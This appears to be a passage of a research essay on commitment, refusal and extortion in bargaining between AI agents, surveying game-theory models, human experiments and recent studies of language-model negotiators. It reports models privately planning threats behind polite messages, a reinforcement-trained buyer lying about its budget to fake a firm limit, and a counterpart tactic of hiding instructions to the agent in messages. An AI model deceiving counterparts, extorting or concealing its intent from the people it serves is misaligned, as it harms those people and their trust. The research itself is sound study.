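Above 60%, agents that demand 8 start to hold back because the 2 units they would lose in a collision begin to matter. Agents that face a demand for everything don't have that reason.

#### When greed makes the other side firmer

Dutta objects to the way Ellingsen and Miettinen let commitments fail. In their model, each negotiator has a fixed probability of being forced to back down, whatever the other side does, so sometimes both back down at once. But if backing down were instead a choice that carried only a small penalty, a negotiator would want to stick to its demand when the other side gave in.

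In Dutta's alternative, the cost of backing down can be anything from zero to more than the stake, and both sides get slightly noisy information about these costs before they decide. If both face the same cost, conflict disappears in equilibrium once the noise is small enough. It also disappears if their costs are independent, as long as high costs are at least as likely as under a uniform distribution.

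A larger demand makes the other side less likely to give in. If Bob demands 8 of 10 units and won't budge, Alice gains 2 by giving in, so she does it only if she loses less than 2 by backing down. If he had demanded 6, she would have given in for any loss below 4. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models a longer negotiation based on this effect. In that model, bargainers who know each other well agree immediately, though other equilibria involve delay.

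Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, gets a similar result from a simpler model. When two sides only announce demands, any pair that adds up to the whole stake is an equilibrium. Rasmusen instead lets each side choose how tough to be and assumes extra toughness always increases the risk that talks fail. An even split is then the only equilibrium. Roughly, a side with a small share has less to lose from failure and more to gain from toughness, so it keeps pushing until the shares are equal. Graded refusers create this kind of risk on purpose, because each extra unit Bob demands makes Alice more likely to refuse.

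These models are reassuring about negotiators who can back down by accepting a penalty, but less so about a Bob who has rewritten his values and can't back down whatever the penalty. He would be equally firm whether Alice's demand was modest or greedy. AI agents that make their commitments absolute would therefore remove the effect that punishes greed in Dutta's model.

Commitments that lapse over time would be less dangerous. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that each lapse at a random time. The two sides begin with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment lapses, so they lose time but not the whole stake. The terms are more equal when commitments tend to lapse sooner.

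#### What people do

People given perfect commitments behave much better than Ellingsen and Miettinen's model would suggest. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of participants divide 12 euros. One proposed a split and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both could first bind themselves to a minimum share at the same time, with no way to back down.

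Both sides mostly committed to about half. In the late rounds they lost almost none of the money, while participants who couldn't commit still lost a significant amount through refusals. A self-interested responder should instead have committed to 10 euros, leaving the proposer no more than it would get from conflict, and the proposer should have made no commitment and taken whatever remained. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the observed pattern.

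This is good evidence that a fair split can coordinate two rigid bargainers. But the participants had several rounds of practice with different partners, and an even split of euros is an obvious standard. Two AI agents with unusual goals may have neither advantage when they first bargain over something important.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which some responders knew the proposer's commitment before making their own. Knowing it didn't change what they committed to, so people too can fail to adapt even when they see the other side's commitment first.

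### Whether to assume equilibrium

Most of these models assume a Nash equilibrium, which the two sides can count on reaching only if each predicts the other correctly. DiGiovanni doubts that AI bargainers would predict each other correctly. They could choose among a vast range of conditional programs, so each would be uncertain about the other's choice. They would also have a reason to stay uncertain, because an agent that learns what the other will do may get a worse deal as a result.

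The assumption matters a great deal in the game of Chicken from the first section, where each side either binds itself to 8 or stays flexible. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, they fight 36% of the time. But if each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will bind itself, which is below the threshold of 60%, both bind themselves and conflict is certain. If each thinks the chance is 70%, both stay flexible and there is no conflict. The equilibrium figure could therefore be far too low or far too high, depending on what the agents believe.

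Defenders of the assumption argue that capable agents would have accurate beliefs. Bob could study how Alice has bargained before, or put himself in her place and ask what a rational agent would do. DiGiovanni replies that her past negotiations may have been minor and that she may have changed her strategy since. Putting himself in her place helps only if she reasons as he does.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard suggests in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), a discussion of game theory, that the correct theory of rationality may permit more than one choice. Bob could then know Alice's situation, that she is rational, and what rationality requires, and still not know what she will do.

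Reading her code might not settle it either. Gibbard imagines two robots that can see each other's whole program playing ampeh, a game from Ghana in which two players clap and then each jump onto one foot. One player wins if they land on the same foot, and the other wins if they don't. If both robots could predict each other in time, both would win, which is impossible, so at least one of them can't. Alice and Bob's interests overlap more than the robots' do, but they may face the same limit if each tries to respond to the other's final choice.

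Gibbard also identifies a mistake that could make both of them too bold. Suppose Alice is sure that she will reason correctly and that Bob will have foreseen her conclusion. She can then say, "If I am going to bind myself, he already expects it." It doesn't follow that he would have expected it if she were to bind herself. Gibbard compares this to a person who is good at arithmetic, is owed prizes of $58 and $67, and will get the money only by naming the right total. That person can think, "If I'm going to answer $130, the total must be $130," but this is no reason to answer $130, because the total is $125 whatever the answer. Two drivers who both make this mistake in a game of Chicken hold their course and crash.

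Followers of functional decision theory would answer that Bob has sometimes modelled Alice, and that his prediction then depends on her decision. That reply is fair in those cases. But if each commits without the other seeing it, and neither has a good model of the other, refusing can't have influenced either of them.

Doubts about equilibrium do less to undermine the 64% figure, because the three steps that lead to it don't require Alice to guess Bob's choice correctly. They only remove options that would be worse for her whatever he did, and then rely on each side knowing that the other has done the same. The assumption that nobody would insist on 5 for its own sake is more doubtful.

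If some counterparts insist on half, which is 5, and can't be persuaded to take less, an agent that demands everything gets nothing from them, while a flexible agent gets 5. Suppose attempts to commit succeed 80% of the time. Once more than a sixth of counterparts insist on half, demanding everything is no longer worthwhile if all the remaining agents do it. Once half of counterparts insist on 5, no agent gains by demanding everything. Bob doesn't have to inspect any particular counterpart for this to work, but he does need a roughly accurate idea of how common such agents are.

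## Whether refusal spreads in repeated dealings and populations

If half of all agents insisted on 5, demanding everything would bring no advantage. But an agent may have little reason to be one of them, because most of the benefit of refusing goes to others. Suppose Alice refuses Bob's demand for 8, and news of her refusal prevents 20 similar demands later, spread evenly over 100 possible targets that include Alice. Each prevented demand leaves its target with 5 units instead of 2, so the targets gain 60 units in total. Alice's expected share is 0.6 units, less than the 2 she gave up by refusing, so she would rather concede and let someone else refuse.

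### How refusers win and then fade

In *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, Ellingsen (1997) asked which bargaining habits would survive if the more successful ones spread. Agents in the model can recognise each other's strategies. An obstinate agent demands the same amount from everyone. A responsive agent takes whatever an obstinate counterpart leaves, and splits the stake evenly with another responsive agent. In our terms, a flat refuser is an obstinate agent that demands 5, a committed Bob is one that demands 8, and a conceder is responsive.

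Ellingsen found that when everyone knows the size of the stake, the only outcome that lasts is an equal split. Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) report in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* that stable populations contain only refusers and responsive agents, and that more than half are refusers. Suppose the stake is 10 and refusers make up 60% of the population. Everyone gets 5, and a newcomer that demands all 10 succeeds only with the responsive 40%, so it averages 4 and dies out. If refusers made up only 40%, the newcomer would average 6 and multiply. The threshold is the same as the one-shot deterrence threshold for a total demand, but here greedy agents disappear because they do badly, without anyone having to foresee that they will.

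These populations are only weakly stable. As long as all deals are fair, refusers and responsive agents do equally well, so nothing keeps the refusers in the majority. A responsive agent never does worse than a refuser in this model. It gets 2 from an agent that demands 8, while a refuser gets nothing, and it gets more than a refuser does from an agent that asks for less than half.

Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 such agents over 50,000 rounds. From time to time the agents copied others, favouring the successful ones, and occasionally one picked a strategy at random. Without responsive agents, the even split took over quickly and stayed. With them, one typical run went like this:

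1. For almost 20,000 rounds, nearly everyone was a refuser.
2. Many agents then became responsive, partly by chance and partly because a few agents briefly asked for only 2, which rewarded anyone who took the other 8. Most deals were still even.
3. Around round 23,000, a few agents began to demand everything. They found plenty of responsive agents to exploit, and they multiplied until nobody was left to give in.
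4. Payoffs fell almost to zero, and the even split took almost 10,000 rounds to recover.

Such breakdowns were shorter when agents could see how more of the others were doing. In one set of simulations, agents averaged about 3 units when they could compare 5 others and 4.6 when they could compare all 100.

I find this the most worrying result for refusal, because a developer who compared refusers and conceders while no one was using commitment tactics would see no difference in their results, and might replace the refusers with more flexible agents.

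Uncertainty makes things worse. Ellingsen found that in noisy enough environments, responsive agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations end in conflict.

### Making conceders pay for conceding

Refusal would be more durable if agents lost something by conceding. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people who propose splits and 100 who receive them, then added AI agents to each group. Proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept a tenth. The simulated people copy those who do well.

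AI receivers that always insisted on half spread fairness much better than AI proposers that always offered it. One strict receiver was enough when people copied each other almost at random, but it took about 58 when people nearly always copied whoever earned more. In the latter case, generous proposers had no effect. A receiver who accepts anything gets the same generous offer as one who insists on half, so receivers have no reason to insist.

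Another kind of AI proposer sustained fairness with fewer AI agents. It predicted what each receiver would accept and offered half only to those who would refuse less, so people gained by insisting on half. Song and colleagues assume that these predictions are always right.

If Bob can tell refusers from conceders and demands 8 only from the conceders, refusers earn more, so refusal spreads by itself.

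Repeated dealings with the same partner can also penalise softness. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, study a game in which one side offers half or very little while the other demands half or very little. If the two sides meet only once, only unfair play is evolutionarily stable. If they meet repeatedly, the side making offers can copy the other side's last demand, so anyone who lowers their demand gets lower offers from the next round on. When the expected number of rounds is above a critical value, players who copy in this way and partners who always insist on half can together resist unfair newcomers. In shorter games, fairness depends on both sides copying each other.

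### When one concession becomes the precedent

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, works out a similar idea for players who can bind themselves. Two players divide a new stake every period. Each first chooses whether to stay flexible or to pay a small cost and commit to some share, which must be at least half. What happens next depends on both choices:

- If only one player commits, that player gets the share it committed to and the other gets the rest.
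- If both commit to half, they get half each.
- If their commitments add up to more than the whole, they destroy that period's stake.
- If both stay flexible, they divide the stake according to the status quo, which is the division from the last period without a conflict.

Players value each extra unit less than the one before, so an even split creates the most total value. If the value of a share is the square root of its size, two halves are worth 1.41 in total, while the whole stake is worth 1 to a single owner.

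In a benchmark where the players' choices don't affect the status quo, as in a single negotiation, nobody ever commits to less than everything. The reasons are much the same as in Ellingsen and Miettinen's model. Only demands above a player's status quo share can be worth their cost, and any two such demands from opposing players are incompatible.

Mixing the maximum demand with flexibility then rules out moderate demands. Suppose the status quo is 5 and 5. Instead of committing to 8, you could commit to all 10 with 80% probability and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, this averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 units, compared with 8. Against a committed opponent, you do no worse than with 8, and you incur the commitment cost less often. Committing to 8 is therefore a mistake, and so is any other moderate demand. The players end up with a total value of at most 1.

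The result changes when each peaceful division becomes the next status quo. If Alice lets Bob have everything in one period, her status quo share in the next is zero. In the equilibria that Pei constructs, her expected payoff from then on is zero, and his is nearly the whole stake in every period. She therefore has a strong reason to commit to half, since she can lose the stakes of all later periods by conceding but loses only one period's stake in a collision.

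She can't do it every single time, though. If both players always committed to half, either could save the cost by staying flexible for a period. And if Alice were often flexible, Bob would seize everything. In equilibrium each player therefore mixes three actions, and the mixture leans heavily toward half. Suppose the value of a share is its square root, players care 1% less about each period than about the one before, and a commitment costs 1% of what the whole stake is worth. Pei's equations then give these frequencies at an even status quo:

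| Action | How often each player takes it |
|---|---|
| Commits to half | 97.6% |
| Stays flexible | 2.4% |
| Commits to everything | 0.015% |

Bob takes over only if he demands everything in a period when Alice is flexible. One player or the other does this about once in 150,000 periods. As players become more patient and commitments become cheaper, they commit to demanding half in almost all periods. They also don't need to threaten each other with long stretches of conflict, since the expected loss from conflict stays negligible whatever the status quo.

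Pei proves that such equilibria exist, but two agents might not find one. Precedent also gives Bob more to gain, because a single win could be worth years of income. Alice is safe only because she almost never gives him the chance to win.

### Extortion without a stated demand

In a repeated relationship, Bob can take an unfair share without announcing any demand. Researchers usually study this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

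Press and Dyson discovered strategies that fix the relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy keeps Bob's gain over mutual defection at a chosen multiple χ of Alice's:

Bob's average − 1 = χ × (Alice's average − 1)

One version with χ = 3 cooperates 69.2% of the time after both players cooperate, 53.8% of the time after Bob alone defects, and never after Alice defects. If Bob can't change this strategy, Alice earns most by cooperating in every round, which gives her an average of 1.91 and Bob 3.73. This resembles the running example, where giving in is best once Bob has bound himself.

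Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reverse the roles. They look for fixed strategies for Alice against which a Bob who can still adjust χ earns less the greedier he is. They call these strategies "unbending". One family is generous, in the sense that Alice's shortfall from the cooperative payoff of 3 is always a multiple κ of Bob's:

Alice's average − 3 = κ × (Bob's average − 3)

Both equations have to hold, so together they determine Bob's average:

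(*P*(χ − 1) + *R*χ(κ − 1)) / (χκ − 1)

Here *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation and *P* the payoff from mutual defection, 3 and 1 in this case. With κ = 2, the averages per round are as follows (Alice's first):

| Bob's multiple χ | Alice always cooperates | Alice is unbending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 2.25, 3.50 | 1.67, 2.33 |
| 3 | 1.91, 3.73 | 1.40, 2.20 |
| 10 | 1.31, 4.13 | 1.11, 2.05 |

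Bob gains from being greedy if Alice gives in, but if she is unbending, he does best with χ = 1, which is fair. At χ = 3, holding out lowers her payoff by about 0.5 per round and his by about 1.5.

Extortion can turn out even worse for Bob under different payoffs. Let *T* be what a lone defector gets, *S* what the exploited player gets, and *P* what each player gets when both defect. With the standard payoffs, *T* + *S* is more than 2*P*, and an extortioner never earns less than its partner. But if *T* + *S* is less than 2*P*, both players can earn less than *P*, and Bob's multiple then makes his loss larger than his partner's.

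Chen and Fu's example has *R* = 1, *S* = −3, *T* = 2 and *P* = 0. Suppose Alice plays Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats a move after a good result and switches after a bad one. By their formulas, Bob averages −0.45 and Alice −0.23 when χ is 2, while Bob averages −0.52 and Alice −0.17 when χ is 3. Here, being greedier lowers Bob's payoff and raises Alice's, although she could have had 0 by always defecting.

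All this assumes that Alice is fixed and Bob adapts, whereas Press and Dyson assumed the opposite. Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds. If Alice adapts very slowly, the outcome approaches the one they found with Alice fixed, and if Bob adapts very slowly, it approaches Press and Dyson's. Between these extremes, they find an arms race in which quick gains can reduce a player's later influence. So repetition alone doesn't determine which player has to adjust to the other.

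Extortioners also do badly against each other, since two of them end up defecting forever. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a tournament of 204 strategies. The strategies that won the most matches behaved extortionately but often got stuck in mutual defection. Those with the highest total scores extorted many of the weaker strategies but not each other.

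### Do people hold out?

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against computer programs without telling them what they were playing against. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, but less than the generous programs did. People cooperated 34.2% of the time with extortioners and 67.7% of the time with generous programs. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10% less lowered a person's earnings by 1.1 cents per round and the program's by 2.9 cents. By the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortioners refused to cooperate at all.

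Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found conditions under which resistance to extortion fades. They varied the length of the game and whether people knew that their opponent was a computer. When people knew this and played 500 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than mutual cooperation would have earned. When people didn't know they were playing a computer, the generous program did better, however long the game was.

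Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect less fairness from a machine and need time to work out how it behaves. So if Alice's human owner knows that Bob is software and has watched him hold firm hundreds of times, the owner may accept that he won't change and agree to his terms.

People can also persist in extortion when their partners resist. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds. In some pairs, one player was offered an extra €10 for earning at least 10% more than the other. Ten of the 18 players offered this bonus earned it. Their partners fought back by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. Because of this resistance, extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in games without a bonus, but the bonus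 more than made up the difference.

### Reputation and competition among targets

Becks and Milinski also asked players how much they would like to play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). On average, partners gave generous players a 2.0 and extortioners who alone could win the bonus a 5.1. These ratings would matter if players could leave their partners, but the experiment didn't allow that.

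Whether refusal spreads depends heavily on which side can leave. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let one player deal with two partners at once and, in some groups, swap one of them for a waiting third person every ten rounds. With this power, 13 of 29 players became extortioners, compared with 1 of 17 without it. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, while players with the same power who didn't extort averaged 22.1. The few partners who resisted were usually soon replaced, and many of those replaced said afterward that they regretted it.

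This is close to the worst case for Alice. If Bob can deal with whoever concedes first, he still gets a deal when she refuses, and she loses hers to a rival. Her refusal may then not deter him, even if it would have done so had she been his only counterpart.

A public record can also help Bob. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, let some players try to earn more than they would from full cooperation by cooperating only part of the time. These players met a new partner every round. None succeeded when partners could see only their last move. When partners could see how often they had cooperated overall, 34% succeeded when choosing round by round, and 59% when choosing a strategy in advance. Each new partner could see from a record of cooperating three quarters of the time that going along was still better than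 refusing. Bob's partners could draw the same conclusion from a record of never settling for less than 8.

Targets could counter this by sharing the loss from refusing. In the opening example, the other 99 targets could make up Alice's loss of 2 units by giving her about 0.02 units each, and they would still be much better off. But each would prefer that the others contribute, and Bob can offer slightly better terms to the first target who stops refusing.

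AI agents may have a simpler solution, because one owner can run many copies. An owner of four of the 100 targets would expect a refusal to lose 2 units but bring in 2.4, and so would want all four to refuse. But an owner with many copies of Bob can make the same calculation and accept some conflicts now so that later targets take the other copies seriously. I expect repetition to favour refusers where they are easy to recognise and Bob can't easily replace them, and to favour committers where targets compete for his business.

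### How steep the penalty has to be

Since some agents will probably always concede, refusers need a policy that works despite them. Yudkowsky described the problem in the discussion under *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two agents from a population each state which deals they would accept, and they get the best deal acceptable to both. Most agents in the population accept less than the fair split only if the other side also does worse, but a few would accept an exploitative deal.

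If agents lose nothing with the majority by skewing their idea of fairness, a single exploitable agent gives all of them a reason to skew theirs. The skewed agents then meet each other and waste much of what they could have shared. For instance, under Armstrong's scheme, which has no penalty, two agents that each claim 8 out of 10 get 2 each and waste the other 6.

The penalty therefore has to outweigh what a greedy agent can win from the exploitable few. Suppose a fraction *d* of agents would let Bob have 8, and claiming 8 from any of the others leaves him *m* units below the fair 5. His claim fails to pay only if

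*m* > 3*d* / (1 − *d*)

If 10% of agents are exploitable, an agent who uses commitment tactics must lose at least a third of a unit with the others to be deterred. The required loss rises to 1 unit if 25% are exploitable and 3 units if half are. Under the lenient curve from Arbital, he loses only about 0.02 units, which is too little to deter him even if 1% of agents are exploitable.

A commenter objected that agents who adjust their idea of fairness to suit the population can be exploited. Another replied that this depends on the direction of the adjustment, since an agent can adjust in its own favour and refuse to adjust against it. But Yudkowsky worries that agents will do exactly that, adjusting in their own favour.

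The simulations suggest setting the penalty higher than the present number of conceders requires, because conceders can multiply unnoticed while deals are fair.

### A single, very large encounter

Much of this fails if Alice and Bob meet only once, over something that matters more than all their other dealings combined, as two AI systems might when dividing control of a critical resource. Alice can't recover what she loses by refusing, and no agents will treat the result as a precedent in later negotiations. Pei's benchmark then applies, in which nobody commits to demanding less than everything. Selection doesn't help, because it removes greedy agents only after many of them have failed, and here the first failure may destroy the whole stake.

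Other targets can't easily compensate her, because they may have nothing comparable to give. Coming out ahead may also be worth far more than the units themselves if it lets the winner dominate afterward. Bob would then be like the students who kept extorting for the bonus.

Bob may reasonably doubt that Alice would hold out when she has an enormous amount to lose, even if she has a record of refusing in smaller matters, because she gave up little in those cases. Her owner might also send a different agent to the negotiation that matters most. Years of fair dealing could still leave both sides with a habit of splitting evenly, which would help if neither expected the other to abandon it.

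One partial remedy would be to divide the stake into instalments and bargain over each in turn, so that a collision destroys only one instalment and a concession affects later bargaining. This wouldn't work if whoever won the first instalment could use it to seize the rest.

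## How language-model agents respond to firm demands

So far Alice and Bob have been idealised agents that work out what each policy would earn them. Most real AI agents are language models, which learn their bargaining habits from human writing and later training, so we can find out how they treat a committed demand only by running experiments. Researchers tested them in many bargaining games in 2025 and 2026, though nearly always against counterparts that sounded firm but could still back down.

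### Answering pressure with pressure

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, divide the space on a road. One represented self-driving cars and the other represented cars with human drivers. In each of up to five rounds, each copy publicly claimed a share of the road, with a message, and privately recorded a target share, with a note. They reached a deal once their claims added up to no more than the whole road. Of 1,080 negotiations, 69% ended in a deal.

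The same model then labelled each message and note by its attitude toward the other side. "Dismiss" meant calling the other side's position unreasonable, "push" meant urging it to change, and "threat" meant promising to make things worse for it if it didn't. In negotiations that failed, an agent that had just been pushed raised its own claim 67% of the time and lowered it 24% of the time. In negotiations that succeeded, it raised its claim 42% of the time and lowered it 52%. The figures for successful negotiations come from few cases, because only 20 of the 750 included a raised claim after a push or a dismissal. All 330 failed negotiations included one, but they also ran longer, which gave agents more chances to escalate.

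The agents' private notes often differed in tone from their messages, and the labels for the two matched in only 44.5% of 4,958 turns. Agents whose notes showed they meant to push did so openly 42% of the time, gave reasons instead 14% of the time, and made a threat 9% of the time. Agents planned a threat in only 16 notes. But even when the tone differed, an agent's public claim often matched its private target, so its politeness was a poor guide to what it wanted.

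Refusing also had little downside in this game. If talks failed, the two groups split the road in proportion to their traffic, with about a third of the value lost to delay. With equal traffic, an agent that refused everything would get the equivalent of 3.3 units out of 10, more than the 2 units Bob would leave, so even a causal reasoner should have refused.

### Final offers that were bluffs

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) as personal agents handling refunds, bills and private sales. Each model played each of 1,435 scenarios once, against a scripted counterpart that used one of seven tactics. To succeed, an agent had to get a deal within its user's limits, or walk away if no such deal existed, without exceeding its authority or revealing private information.

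| Counterpart's tactic | Average success | Change from cooperative counterpart (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 38% | – |
| Starts very low and concedes slowly | 30% | −7 |
| Claims its offer is final | 29% | −9 |
| Sets a false deadline | 37% | 0 |
| Invents a legal or policy limit | 38% | +1 |
| Fishes for private information | 35% | −3 |
| Hides instructions to the agent in a message | 25% | −12 |

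False deadlines and invented limits made almost no difference to agents' success. In those scenarios the counterpart kept improving its offers at the usual pace, so an agent could do well by ignoring the stated deadline or limit. When the counterpart claimed its offer was final, it also held back concessions, which may explain the drop in success better than the claim itself.

All these final offers were bluffs. Private individuals gave way after two firm rejections, and companies that said nobody could review their decision always had someone who could. Agents asked for that review in 56% of cases. However, a rule-based agent that never conceded drove its counterpart away in 97% of scenarios and succeeded in only 13%, mostly where walking away was correct. A rule-based agent that shared evidence, asked for a review and kept its limit secret succeeded in 92%.

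Fifteen of the 17 language models accepted less than their user's minimum in at most 6% of scenarios. But the models revealed that minimum in 2% to 80% of scenarios, and the counterpart then offered exactly that amount. An agent can therefore follow a flat refusal policy perfectly and still give away everything above its minimum. The policy protects Alice's fair share only if she sets the minimum at the fair split rather than the least she could accept.

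Firm demands worked better when the agent making them had a real alternative. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six models each play against a copy of itself on 80 boards, mostly once per board and type of contract. Players crossed a grid by using up coloured chips, some of which only the other player had. Under one type of contract, each could make the other an enforced promise of up to 20 points for when it finished.

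On boards where both players needed help, those who used deadline pressure gained a net 1.3 points on average. On boards where only one needed help, the same tactic usually led to a net loss, but players who could finish alone and made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained 7.4 points on average. These players didn't need the other to accept, so their offers were closer to warnings than to Bob's tactic. The players chose their own tactics, so part of these gains may reflect the situations in which they used them.

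The stronger player's advantage disappeared under another type of contract, in which players agreed whose chips would pay for which squares. On the unequal boards, nearly half of those contracts gave both players the same number of squares, and the stronger player did no better than without a contract. Wyse and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't work out which routes a better contract would open up, so they settled for an equal split.

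### Habit or calculation

A model might refuse an unfair offer because people in its training data do so, or because it calculates that refusing earns more. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, separated these explanations by changing how many points a refusal earned. Twelve open-weight models received fixed ultimatum offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100, with 20 games at each offer. Refusing earned nothing in the ordinary version and 40 points in the altered one, where a model maximizing its points should have refused any offer below 40.

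Only one model refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. It was also the only model in the group with special training in reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted everything, taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Two others refused nearly every offer in the ordinary version of the game, where refusing only lost them points. Qwen3-32B began to refuse low offers once refusing could earn it more points, but it still accepted 33 and 37. People usually accept offers of about a third or more, so Bin Tareaf concludes that the model had memorised that boundary.

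*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found signs that models refuse out of habit. Its experiments steered models toward sadness or disgust before showing them unfair splits, and most then refused more often, as people do, even though the mood didn't change the payoffs. The models may have learned the results of well-known experiments on people.

Firmness can also depend on whether an agent is buying or selling. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measured how rigidly buyers and sellers held their positions. People scored between 0.64 and 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller.

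A habit of refusing could still protect Alice if it were stable and Bob knew about it. But Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two options in a prisoner's dilemma made one model cooperate 58 percentage points less often. If Alice's refusals were that sensitive to presentation, Bob could look for a wording she would accept.

Better reasoning wouldn't necessarily help her either, because a model that simply maximised its points would give in to a Bob who is bound to his demand, as a causal reasoner does. Bin Tareaf's test doesn't measure whether any model would refuse the demand anyway, as an updateless agent might.

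#### What models do when nobody can retaliate

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) offers indirect evidence from repeated games. The study tested 25 models on 38 games, over 51,906 trials. In ten-round games that tested cooperation, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. An agent that behaved like Gemini might refuse Bob only while it expected to meet others like him. An agent that behaved like Claude might refuse him even without that expectation, though Affonso couldn't rule out that Claude just hadn't reasoned backward from the last round.

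Large demands were uncommon. When models from different developers each named the share they wanted, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%, and the more cooperative models didn't ask for less than the others. Most models also avoided risk. The tests included the game of Chicken, but the main results group games into broad categories, so they don't show how often a model swerved when its opponent held firm.

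Models were much more stubborn in simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival powers through 21 crises over 329 turns. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although surrender was an option. But every crisis ended with a winner and a loser, so backing down didn't leave a model with anything like Alice's 2 units. Both sides also chose their actions simultaneously and could depart from what they had announced, so neither could bind itself first.

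### Training models to hold firm

Training can make a model much less likely to give in to pressure. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate as a buyer, using 802 products. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, or zero if talks failed.

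The buyer model first learned to open with very low offers. Sellers kept walking away, and it closed fewer deals than at any other point in training. It then made more moderate offers, and returned to low ones once it had become more persuasive. On 128 new products, with four attempts at each, it earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4. Against a seller instructed to refuse nearly everything, it earned 0.12 and GPT-5.4 earned about zero. Firmness lost it some deals. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer reached a deal 75% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer, but it still earned more than twice as much on average.

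It also learned to fake commitments. In one negotiation it had a budget of $56 but told the seller it could pay no more than $30, and it got that price. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports similar behavior in smaller models. After reinforcement learning, phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" appeared in 13.3% of messages in a haggling game. In another game, training made models less likely to give in after a rejection. The same training can therefore teach an agent both to resist Bob's tactics and to use them, and developers who reward only the agent's own earnings have no reason to expect it to learn one without the other.

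A poorly designed reward can have the opposite effect. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that a model that had learned to be selective became less so during reinforcement learning, because the reward was zero both for walking away and for accepting a deal worse than no deal. It suggests penalising such deals. To train Alice as a flat refuser, her developers would also have to penalise deals that are better than no deal but worse than a fair one.

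Prompts can change behaviour too. In the road-sharing experiment, two copies told to bargain aggressively reached a deal about 30% of the time, while two told to be fair almost always did. But the instructions Liu tried on one of the personal agents didn't help. A checklist of duties had no significant effect, and a stricter set of instructions cut deals from 59% to 26% of scenarios and lowered success by 7 points. Code that blocked unauthorised deals stopped nearly all of them, which suggests that Alice's owner should put the refusal in code outside the model. A prompt can also favour Bob. One that Oesterheld and colleagues used in their surrogate-goal experiments told models always to give in to highly effective threats.

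### An opponent that cannot back down

No language model in these experiments faced an opponent that had rewritten its own values, or one that the model could verify was unable to back down. There seems to be no published test of either.

The closest experiments use games in which each player submits a program and the programs can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write such programs. The best models scored over 85% on a test of reasoning about the code, and some wrote programs that analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it. Models like these could probably understand a program that rejects every offer below 8.

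Understanding each other's code wouldn't tell the agents what to do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) includes "constant" programs, which ignore the other side's code and always make the same move. If Bob is bound to demand 8, he is a constant program. When two moves form an equilibrium in the original game, the constant programs that make those moves also form one, because neither player can change the other's move by submitting a different program. Bob taking 8 and Alice accepting 2 therefore remains an equilibrium even when both can read each other's code.

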